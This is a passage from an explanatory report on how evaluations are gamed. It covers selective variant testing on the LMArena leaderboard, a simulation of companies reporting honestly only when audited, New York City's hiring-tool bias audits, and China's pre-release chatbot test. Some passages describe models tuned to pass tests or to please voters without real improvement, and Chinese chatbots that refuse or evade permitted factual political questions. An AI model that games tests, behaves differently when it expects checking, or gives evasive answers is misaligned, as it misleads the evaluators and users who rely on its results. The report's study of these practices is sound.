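Meta ran these tests shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, a version that Meta had labelled "experimental" reached second place, and many users assumed it was the version they could download. The downloadable version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the leaderboard entry. The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims* reports that Meta later acknowledged optimising the entry for the leaderboard, and that the ordinary version scored much worse. Singh and colleagues never saw the scores of the 27 variants, so nobody outside Meta and Arena can say how much of the second-place ranking came from picking the best variant and how much from tuning for the voters.

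Private entries also give developers more data, because a developer that serves its own model sees every prompt visitors send it. Cohere collected 5.9% of prompts with one variant and 19.4% with three. Arena also showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in 34% of the sampled comparisons, while the start-up Reka never exceeded 3.3%. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined.

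To measure how much such data help, the team trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in the share of training material that came from Arena. They then used GPT-4o to judge each copy against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions taken from the site.

| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam |
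|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the exam score fell slightly, which is a clear conformity effect. It is less clear how much of the gain would carry over to the live site. ArenaHard normally ranks models in nearly the same order as human voters do, but it may not do so for a model trained on data so similar to the test.

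### The arithmetic of picking the best

Suppose a developer enters N equally good variants and publishes only the highest rating. The variants' measured ratings differ only through random error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the expected inflation in the published rating is the standard deviation of the error multiplied by the average maximum of N random draws from a standard normal distribution.

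| Variants entered | Expected inflation in standard deviations | In points, with 3,000 votes each | In points, with 1,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 7 | 13 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 | 22 |

The first few extra variants help most. With 3,000 votes, going from 1 variant to 5 adds 7 points, and the next 22 add only about 5 more. Singh and colleagues estimate the effect with √(2 ln N), which overstates it, giving 2.57 standard deviations for 27 variants. A lead of 13 points means winning about 52% of comparisons instead of 50%. No user would notice that difference, but it can move a model up several places.

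Singh and colleagues tested this on the real site by entering the same Cohere image model twice without telling the operators. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. Both scores had a margin of error of around 20 points, so the difference is ordinary noise, but a developer that may publish only the better score can gain four places from it.

In practice the variants also differ in quality. Suppose their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 3,000 votes each, the highest-scoring of 27 variants will then score about 42 points above the average, with about 38 points due to a real difference in quality and 4 due to luck. So most of the gain comes from finding a variant that voters do prefer. The published rating is nearly accurate for that variant, but the comparison between developers is still unfair, because a rival with an equally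 good set of variants and only one entry would, on average, publish a score 42 points lower.

### The operators' reply and the rules since

The operators disputed much of the paper. A simulation in an early version suggested that testing ten variants could add about 100 points to a developer's score. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators objected that the simulation did not use the Bradley-Terry model and that its result depended entirely on an arbitrary choice for the spread of the variants' scores. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and says it fades as new votes arrive. The calculation above gives 14 points for the same case, so the operators' figure is reasonable for variants of equal quality. Singh and colleagues have since revised their simulation, which now gives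 about 50 points for 20 variants of differing quality. Most of the remaining disagreement is about whether choosing a better variant counts as a distortion. The operators think that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

The leaderboard's operators also rejected the charge of favouritism, saying that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for. They pointed to a policy on unreleased models that had been public since March 2024. But in the same reply they promised that a future version of the policy would say explicitly that every developer may test several variants, so a small laboratory reading the old one could easily have missed the option. Singh and colleagues found no private entries from academic laboratories.

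Another dispute was mostly about definitions. The operators objected to the researchers' figure of 8.8% for open models and gave their own as 40.9%. The researchers had counted only fully open-source models. Their estimate rises to 38.6% with open-weight models included, which anyone can download but under more restrictive licences.

Arena has changed some of its rules. In September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it began marking the scores of models tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, addresses the Llama 4 problem only when a developer wants a score before the official release. The developer must then confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had counted 205 models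 that had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, when the official list had 47.

Arena has not made the two changes that would have limited selection most. It still lets developers test several variants, with no stated maximum, and still gives them the results in private. A developer can also withdraw an unreleased model in the middle of a test, but not a public one.

Arena has a commercial reason to keep developers happy. LMArena (2026) announced in January that it earns its revenue by selling evaluations to AI laboratories and other businesses, at a rate of more than $30 million a year. It named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the organisations it works with. Stricter rules on private testing would apply to the companies that pay for evaluations, though this doesn't show that the ranking favours customers.

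Developers may also be starting to select among models before entering them, which a cap on entries would not prevent. Arena now has a system called AutoEval that predicts how people would vote and ranks a new model in under an hour. Arena suggests using it to shortlist the most promising models from a large pool before the live vote. Because the live voters are new, luck in the earlier round does not inflate the chosen model's live score. But the developer will have selected even more strongly for whatever Arena's visitors like.

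### A simulation of repeated audits

Companies can also choose what to report in settings other than leaderboards. Large online platforms report repeatedly on their content moderation under the EU's Digital Services Act, and an auditor can't check everything. Burnat and Davidson (2026) built a computer simulation of this situation in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*. The simulation contains no data on how real companies behave.

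In each of 12 rounds, the simulated company reports a percentage, where higher is better, and the number of cases behind it. The auditor knows the true figure in the rounds it audits, and flags the reported figure if it differs from the true one by more than chance would explain. For a figure near 50%, the permitted error is 3.1 percentage points for 1,000 cases and 9.8 points for 100. Burnat and Davidson programmed five ways of cheating and ran each 30 times.

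| Strategy | What the company does | Average rounds before detection, with an audit every third round |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Reports the figure from two rounds earlier | 6.4 |
| Drift | Always adds 5 points | 2.0 |
| Cherry-pick | Makes five noisy estimates and reports the highest | 2.7 |
| Attrition | Cuts the sample from 1,000 cases to 100 when the true figure is below 40%, and adds 5 points | never |
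| OffAuditDrift | Reports honestly when it expects an audit and adds 5 points otherwise | never |

Cherry-pick applies the leaderboard strategy in another setting. Each estimate has a standard deviation of 4 points, so the highest of five should be about 4.7 points too high on average. In the simulation, it was 4.5 points too high.

None of the five monitoring rules caught every strategy. A single audit missed the same two strategies as regular audits, and so did four audits on randomly chosen but announced dates. Requiring at least 500 cases exposed Attrition at the first audit, but it would also flag an honest company that has few cases. Another rule required audits every round once an audit had found a gap of more than 4 points. It halved the unaudited exaggeration from Drift compared with regular audits, but had no effect on OffAuditDrift because the auditor never saw a gap.

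Keeping the random dates secret worked better. The company could no longer be honest only on those dates, so Burnat and Davidson had it either exaggerate all the time or guess the dates. The auditor caught both strategies in all 30 runs, taking an average of 1.3 rounds when the company always exaggerated and 2.1 when it guessed.

Much of this follows from how Burnat and Davidson set up the simulation. They chose an exaggeration of 5 points because it lies between 3.1 and 9.8 points, where shrinking the sample hides it. The simulated company has no costs, is not deterred by penalties and never changes its strategy after being caught. The results therefore identify loopholes in particular rules, but a regulator cannot use them to estimate how often companies would exploit those loopholes.

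### Rules that would limit selection

The simplest remedy is for the developer to register, before the voting starts, which variant it will release. That variant's score is then free of selection bias, however many others the developer tests. The drawback is that the developer can no longer use the votes to choose between variants, and making that choice is a legitimate reason to test in private.

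Developers could keep that option if the site rated the chosen variant only on votes cast after the choice. Arena's "preliminary" label partly addresses the problem, but if 3,000 old votes are pooled with 3,000 new ones, about half of the inflation remains. Arena could drop the old votes, since in July 2026 it recalculated the scores of Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from that month onwards.

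Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants. Anyone could then see that a model was the best of 27 and discount its rating accordingly. Developers would dislike having their failures made public and might submit fewer early versions. Code names would reduce this problem, as long as the list showed which entries came from the same company.

They also propose a limit on retries, for example three variants at a time per developer. With three equally good variants and 3,000 votes each, the expected inflation falls from 13 points to about 5. But a developer that tests three variants at a time, nine times in a row, has still tested 27, so the limit has to cover every variant it enters before a launch.

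Fresh questions make it harder to prepare for a test. Arena's visitors write new ones every day, but 7.3% of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. Removing repeated prompts from the ratings would take away the advantage of having seen them before. It would not have stopped Meta's experimental Llama 4, whose appeal to voters' taste in answers did not depend on knowing the questions in advance.

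## New York City's bias audit law for hiring software

Arena lets developers keep poor results private. New York City tried to prevent this for hiring software. Under Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools must obtain an independent bias audit every year and publish the results, good or bad. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. But most of the employers that researchers have checked have published nothing, and outsiders usually can't tell whether that breaks the law.

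### What an employer has to do

The law covers software that scores, ranks or sorts job applicants or people up for promotion. A typical tool reads CVs and gives each applicant a score. An employer may not use such a tool if the tool's last bias audit is more than a year old. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the official guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), places this duty on the employer, not on the vendor that built the tool. Most employers rent their tools from vendors, and the city has no power over vendors based elsewhere.

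The employer chooses the auditor, and the department keeps no list of approved auditors. The city's rule, reproduced in AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, disqualifies anyone who helped to build or sell the tool, works for the employer or the vendor, or has a financial interest in either.

The employer must then post a summary on the jobs pages of its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and how each group fared. The employer must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least 10 business days before using it. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

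Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer whose audit shows a large disadvantage for Black women may post the result and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The law relies instead on the pressure that public scoring creates. Applicants could avoid employers with bad results, and employers could ask their vendors for fairer tools.

### How the audit measures bias

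The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool moves forward. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest selection rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8.

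If one fewer woman had advanced, the tool would have failed the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) generally treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. It is only a rule of thumb, because an employer may be able to justify a lower ratio and may still lose a discrimination case with a higher one. Local Law 144 requires auditors to calculate the ratio but doesn't mention the rule.

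Auditors calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two. They may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because ratios for small groups are noisy. Suppose a fair tool advances half of all applicants, and the group with the highest rate advances at exactly 50%. A group of 50 people would still get a ratio below 0.8 about 6% of the time by chance. An audit can cover more than a dozen groups, so a single low ratio is weak evidence of bias.

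Many tools produce a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median of all applicants. But employers set their own cut-offs, and a comparison at the median can miss a large gap among the highest scorers. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 520 men and 480 women score above the median. The published ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, and 120 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.67.

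### Who decides whether the law applies

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement, and the city's rule defines this phrase narrowly. The employer must rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

Suppose two employers buy the same scoring software. One gives the score 40% of the weight, and the CV and a phone call 30% each, so it needs an audit. The other weights all three equally and doesn't need one. An employer can therefore avoid the law by adjusting its weights slightly or describing its process differently, and nobody outside the company can easily check.

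For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues read the 46 public comments on a late draft of the rule. Civil society groups often wanted to remove the "substantially assist" test, because employers could use it to exempt themselves. The city kept the test, as industry wanted. The researchers also interviewed 17 experts and practitioners, many of them auditors. Those who knew how the law was drafted said that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition.

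The rule also did not specify what an independent auditor should do, so auditors and their clients decided for themselves. Some interviewees thought an auditor could advise a client on fixing its tool, while others thought giving advice would end the auditor's independence. According to Groves and colleagues, some employers had another department of the same company do the audit and called it independent. The city's guidance excludes anyone who works for the employer from serving as an independent auditor.

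### Why nobody can count the violations

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for employers' bias audits in the autumn of 2023, the way a job applicant might. They had up to 30 minutes for each employer in a random sample of 391, drawn largely from companies that had hired Cornell graduates.

| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Notices to applicants |
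|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. Employers can have innocent reasons for posting nothing, so these results don't show that about 95% of them were breaking the law. An employer may not use such a tool, or its tool may fall outside the law. It may send its notices by email, which the students couldn't see because they didn't apply for jobs. Or it may have posted its audit somewhere they didn't look. Other employers may not know about the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have an audit that they decided not to publish.

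Wright and colleagues call this situation null compliance. A missing report doesn't prove a violation, because outsiders don't know whether the law applies to that employer. Researchers can count the employers that comply, but they can't calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many employers the law covers.

The researchers also surveyed the employers through emails from Consumer Reports. Of the 26 that completed the survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some of them are probably right. One company said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York in order to comply with the law. This is scope avoidance, though the company changed its practice and not just its description of it.

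Other cases were less clear. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not covered. Others told applicants that they did not rely solely on automated tools, which is not enough to exempt them from the law. The 26 replies came from about 7% of the employers contacted, and a company with something to hide is unlikely to answer a survey, so 23 in 26 is not a reliable estimate for employers in general.

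Gerchick and colleagues found more audits, but not many, in a longer search that took hundreds of hours. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports, which contained 116 audits of particular tools and positions. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, though the law would not cover all of it.

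### What the published audits contain

The 18 employers in the Cornell study had posted 13 distinct reports with 386 impact ratios, of which nine were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. The two results are roughly consistent because each audit contains many ratios, about 30 per report in the Cornell study. If every ratio had the same 2.3% chance of being low, about half of the reports of that size would contain at least one. This calculation is rough because low ratios probably cluster in particular reports. In Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection, all the low ratios came from comparisons by race, alone or combined with sex.

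Of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, 83% also lacked the sex or race of some applicants, whom the auditor has to leave out of the ratios. In several audits, these applicants far outnumbered the rest.

Leaving out applicants who did not give their sex can change the ratio. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advanced, and another 20 applicants did not give their sex. The published ratio for women would be 0.90. If all 20 were women and none of them advanced, the women's selection rate would be 45/120, or 37.5%, and the ratio would be 0.75. If all 20 women had advanced, the ratio would be 1.08.

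Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges wherever an audit gave the number of missing applicants, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this is an extreme case, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the share fell to 28%. Auditors could narrow the range by reporting how many of the missing applicants advanced, but the law requires them to report only how many were missing.

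Some audits contained no data about real applicants. The rule allows test data if an employer has too little data of its own, and 16% of the reports used it. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores will usually look fair, whatever the tool does. Another report used test data that gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

Employers may also pool their data with other users of the same tool. Several companies that used tools from the vendor HireVue, including JetBlue and Citizens, published reports with many identical figures. Pooling may explain this, though the researchers could not confirm it. An applicant to one of these companies can't tell how much of the data came from that company or whether the tool treats that company's applicants fairly.

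Auditors also calculated impact ratios inconsistently. Under the city's definition, no ratio can exceed 1, because each group's rate is divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Yet 54% of the audits had a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups to consider when choosing the highest rate. That choice can decide whether a tool passes the four-fifths rule, which requires a ratio of at least 0.8. Suppose a small group has a selection rate of 60%, a large group 50% and a third group 44%. The third group's ratio is 0.73 if the auditor compares it with the small group, which fails the rule, and 0.88 if the auditor compares it with the large group, which passes.

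### Auditors and the vendors' data

Employers are legally required to get an audit, but the vendor often has the data. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that vendors were reluctant to release information they considered sensitive or proprietary, and that non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers made it harder to obtain. One auditor called the vendor's cooperation one of the biggest obstacles and described having to be fairly aggressive to get the data.

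Some clients supplied little data at first and gave full access only after the early results showed a problem. This can bias the published audits even if nobody falsifies anything, because an employer that gets a bad result supplies more data, while one that gets a good result by luck stops there. The remaining errors will tend to favour the tools, much as errors in leaderboard scores tend to favour a developer that enters several variants.

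The auditor who had pressed the vendor for data also said it would be easy to pick rows that gave excellent results, though they would not do it. In its guidance, the city doesn't specify which period or region the data must cover, and asks only that the audit explain any limits. The city forbids guessing applicants' sex or race, but auditors said people still inferred them from names. One client with no data on sex assumed half its applicants were male because half the population is.

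These accounts can't show how common such practices are, because they come from a small group and some auditors with published audits declined to take part. The auditor who warned about picking rows also said the law had helped by making clients think about responsible AI and put their information about a system into a single document. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to change the industry this way, by getting employers to measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them.

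### When silence is cheaper

If each day counts as one violation, the fines for a violation that lasts all year total at most $1,500 × 365, or $547,500. The maximum could be higher, because the law doesn't specify whether each tool, job posting or applicant counts as a separate violation.

An employer that publishes an unfavourable audit also risks a discrimination claim. The EEOC would normally need a complaint before it could see how a company's hiring tool treats different groups. If the company publishes an impact ratio of 0.7, the agency and any lawyer looking for a case can see this without one. Wright and colleagues point out that no federal body has promised to protect employers from liability for what they disclose under a local law.

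Suppose an employer already has such an audit. A discrimination case would cost it $5 million, and the chance of one each year is 5% if it publishes the audit and 1% if it doesn't. If it doesn't publish, the city has a 2% chance of catching it and would impose the maximum penalty of $547,500.

| Choice | Expected cost of lawsuits | Expected fine | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the bad audit | $250,000 | $0 | $250,000 |
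| Stay silent | $50,000 | $10,950 | $60,950 |

On these invented numbers, breaking the law saves the employer about $189,000 a year. Publishing would become cheaper only if the chance of the fine rose above about 37%. For an employer with a good audit, publishing adds little legal risk, so it may as well comply. If employers reason this way, the public will see mostly good audits. An employer can also avoid commissioning an audit, so it never has a bad result to hide.

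Some evidence suggests that employers withhold bad results. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Auditors also said that many tools on the market, possibly most, violate the four-fifths rule, which is hard to reconcile with nine low ratios out of 386. One employer removed a report with low ratios for two groups before the Cornell search began. It didn't reply when the researchers asked about this, but it may have stopped using the tool.

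Employers may overestimate the legal risk. The first settlement over algorithmic hiring bias, which Wright and colleagues cite, cost iTutorGroup $365,000. That is less than the maximum yearly fine, and the case was unusually clear because the software rejected all older applicants. But a large employer could face a much bigger claim, and even a low risk of a lawsuit can outweigh a fine that almost no employer expects to pay.

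### The city's enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt give a fuller account in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

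The department mostly waited for complaints and received very few. Applicants often don't know that an employer has used a covered tool, and complaining was difficult even for those who knew. When state auditors made test calls to 311, the city's helpline, most never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

The department also evaluated 32 companies. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), it found one problem, while the state found 17 potential violations at the same companies. The potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how employers had posted the results.

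All 32 companies the city examined came from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of employers with published audits. Employers that had published nothing were therefore not examined, which gives employers another reason not to publish an audit.

The city agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, review audits more carefully and monitor whether employers renew them each year. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, citing limited resources, and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The lack of evidence is a weak argument, because an agency that examines only published audits will not find employers that wrongly published nothing. Wright and colleagues had understood the law to give the department no power to investigate on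 its own initiative, but the Comptroller's office concluded that the department had this power and rarely used it.

Sam Levine, who previously directed consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in 2026. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, covers his first ten months. It reports that the department now has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decision-making is among Levine's early priorities. The firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws.

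These changes could raise the chance of a fine, but mainly if the department starts investigating employers that have published nothing. In summer 2026, its web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still directed the public to a complaint form and had no central collection of audits.

### Rules that would leave less to the employer

Wright and colleagues would require an audit of any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. Gerchick and colleagues would require employers to register an audit with the city before using a tool, and the city to keep all the audits in one public place. With both changes, an inspector who found an employer using a scoring tool could check the register, and a missing audit would prove a violation.

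Neither change would stop an employer from using a tool after publishing an audit that shows it is biased. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawmakers could set a minimum impact ratio, though any number would be somewhat arbitrary. According to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), an employer in Illinois now violates civil rights law if its use of AI in employment decisions has a discriminatory effect, under a rule in force since January 2026. Someone still has to find evidence of that effect, which a public audit could provide.

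### Whether hiring became fairer

Nobody knows whether Local Law 144 has made hiring in New York fairer. In the face-analysis audits, researchers could run the same photos through old and new versions of a product, but researchers who study this law see only what employers post. Employers and auditors have sometimes posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, so the earlier results are lost unless someone saved a copy.

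Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023 and could match only 13 of them with a report from 2024. Even these pairs are hard to compare. Some of the 2024 audits appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 audits, while others added newer data or used it to replace the old data. Without a version number, a reader also can't tell whether the vendor had changed the tool. A better ratio could therefore come from a fairer tool, a different group of applicants or a different choice of data.

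The audits also don't compare the software with what replaces it. When a company stops using a tool in New York, people presumably do more of the screening, and no law requires anyone to measure their bias. If those people are more biased than the software was, discrimination will increase even as the number of biased tools falls. The audits don't have to cover age or disability either, so a tool could reject older applicants unfairly and still have perfect impact ratios.

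A proper evaluation would need data on how many people from each demographic group applied and advanced at many employers, with and without automated tools, before and after July 2023. Similar jobs that the same companies advertised elsewhere could serve as a comparison group. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment decision tools affect employees, but a study of employees alone would miss the applicants whom the tools rejected.

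## China's test for chatbots before public release

In China, a company has to satisfy the authorities before it can offer a chatbot to the public. An employer in New York, by contrast, can start using a hiring tool without showing anyone an audit, and the city may never ask for one. A company that fails China's test loses the whole domestic market, which is a bigger threat than any fine or bad score described so far. Chinese models refuse many political questions that other models answer, but it is harder to establish how much of this is due to the test.

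### Who files and who decides

The duty to file comes from the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) summarises the main rules. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites subversion, promotes separatism or harms the nation's image. Before release, any service "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must undergo a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In practice, this covers chatbots and similar services for the public, but not tools that a company builds only for its own staff.

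The filing China requires before a chatbot's public release works as a licence. In *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise explains the procedure under a 2024 draft of the technical standard. The developer submits its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its set of test questions. It tests the model itself or hires an agency of its choice, though industry insiders said almost nobody had hired one. The authorities then get access to the unreleased model and run their own tests, which may differ from those in the standard.

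The CAC counted 238 services that completed the process in 2024. By November 2025 the total had reached 611 services and 306 apps, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. These totals exclude companies that failed or gave up.

### What the standard requires

The national standard GB/T 45654, which took effect in November 2025, sets numerical requirements for applying the general rules. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has translated the final text as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard is officially only recommended. Its drafters included state cybersecurity bodies and many of the companies that have to pass the test, among them Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek.

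The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", such as subversion, separatism and pornography, and nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations, harm to other people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

| What the developer prepares | Minimum size | Updated at least | Result needed to pass |
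|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords | weekly | none |
| Questions for testing generated content | 2,000 | monthly | at least 90% of sampled answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | monthly | at least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | monthly | at most 5% refused |

The tester draws at least 1,000 questions from the first question bank and 300 from each of the other two. The 90% requirement is in the main text, while the two refusal limits are in an appendix of reference methods.

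The test focuses most on politics. Its 2,000 questions must include at least 50 on each of the 17 risks in the first two categories and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130, so the developer can choose the subjects of the remaining 870.

The standard also bars developers from using a source of training data if more than 5% of the sampled content is "illegal and unhealthy". After filtering, people must check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. The developer must repeat the safety assessment after an important update, but the standard doesn't define which updates are important. CSET's translators doubt that the authorities can enforce the stricter requirements while Chinese companies compete so hard and release new models so quickly.

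### Two limits on refusal

The 5% maximum prevents a chatbot from meeting the 95% minimum by refusing every question. The model must also answer ordinary questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes Chinese AI policy as alternating between growth, when the leadership feels technologically behind, and ideological control, when it feels strong. The two refusal limits serve both aims, since a chatbot that avoids every mention of politics would be of little use as a product.

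Meeting one limit makes the other harder to meet because forbidden and permitted questions often cover the same topics. A question about how China's legislature works might belong in one bank and a request for a speech against one-party rule in the other. A keyword filter strict enough to block the request will often block the question too.

Suppose a filter gives each question a danger score and refuses everything above a threshold, and that the scores for forbidden and ordinary questions each follow a normal distribution with the same spread. The filter can refuse 95% of forbidden questions and only 5% of ordinary ones if the two averages are at least 3.29 standard deviations apart. At exactly that distance, if the developer lowers the threshold to refuse 97% of forbidden questions, the filter also refuses about 8% of ordinary ones, and the model fails the test. To refuse 97% and still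 pass, the developer needs a filter that better distinguishes between the two kinds of question.

This matters because developers do aim for 97%. NetEase, a Chinese company that sells compliance services, advised developers to aim for this figure under the 2024 draft and to use 5,000 to 10,000 test questions instead of 2,000. It said that provincial offices of the CAC often demanded higher scores than the standard required. Random variation gives developers another reason to aim higher. In a sample of 300 questions, a model that refuses 95% of forbidden questions on average would pass about 57% of the time, while one that refuses 97% would pass about 98% of the time.

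The developer can make its own test somewhat easier because it writes the questions. It can fill the must-refuse bank with obvious provocations and the must-answer bank with harmless questions about festivals and rivers. Harder questions, such as why a particular journalist went to prison, may then appear in neither. The developer of a specialised model can also leave subjects outside the model's field out of the must-answer bank, as long as it includes them in the must-refuse bank.

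An evasive answer can also pass. When Pan and Xu asked a Chinese model about internet censorship, it left out the blocking system known as the Great Firewall and wrote that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law". This answer isn't a refusal and contains none of the listed political risks. The standard calls for developers to make answers more accurate and helpful but sets no pass mark for accuracy or helpfulness. Limiting refusals may therefore encourage developers to replace them with empty answers.

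### Guesswork and test preparation

In July 2024, the Financial Times described the government's own tests. According to NBC Chicago's summary of the report, local CAC officials asked the models questions, many about politically sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping, and also reviewed training data and safety processes. A source at an AI company in Hangzhou said its model had failed the first round for unclear reasons. The company passed the second time, after months of "guessing and adjusting".

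Secret questions are harder to prepare for, but the Hangzhou company apparently didn't even know what kind of answer had been wrong. A company that can't tell which answers made it fail has reason to tighten its filters on every sensitive subject. Davies, in *Communist AI?*, cites the same report on the usual method, in which developers remove problematic material from the training data and then add a database of sensitive words. Engineers said the first step was difficult because most language models train largely on English text.

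Some groups were already helping companies through the process in 2024. Their staff told the Financial Times about the 5% limit on refusals, in a passage quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*. Stu Woo reported in the Wall Street Journal that they had become a small industry by December 2025. Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, which summarises Woo's report, compares these agencies to test-prep services because they help companies train their chatbots to pass.

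An agency with many clients can learn what officials accept much faster than a single company can by trial and error. This makes the process cheaper for its clients and probably makes their chatbots more alike, since they all receive the same advice. If the agency helps a company build a filter that works on new questions, the chatbot continues to comply after release, as the regulator wanted. Compliance is more symbolic if the agency mainly supplies questions that officials are likely to ask, because the chatbot's test score then improves more than its behavior after release. The press accounts don't give figures that would show which kind of help agencies mostly provide.

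### What Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu tested nine models, four from China and five from the United States, with 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, events censored on social media, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. They asked nearly every model each question in 100 separate conversations. They tested most of the models in 2023 and tested DeepSeek and GPT-4o in 2025.

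In Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even excluding refusals.

Some answers were wrong, such as one Chinese model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it missed the key facts, such as Gao Yu being a journalist who was arrested. The share of completely inaccurate answers ranged from about 8% for BaiChuan and ChatGLM to 22% for DeepSeek, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models in this part of the study. These ranges overlap, so the difference in accuracy is less clear than the difference in refusals. Wrong answers can also result from missing knowledge, though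 that is unlikely to explain why a model as capable as DeepSeek did worse than ChatGLM.

These refusal rates aren't directly comparable with the limits in the standard. Its main text requires models to refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or obviously invite illegal content, and to answer all others. Many of the 145 questions ask for plain facts about a person or an event, so on a literal reading the models should have answered them. But an honest answer about a jailed dissident could count as harming the national image, so the developer has to guess how an official would judge it.

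### The same request in another country

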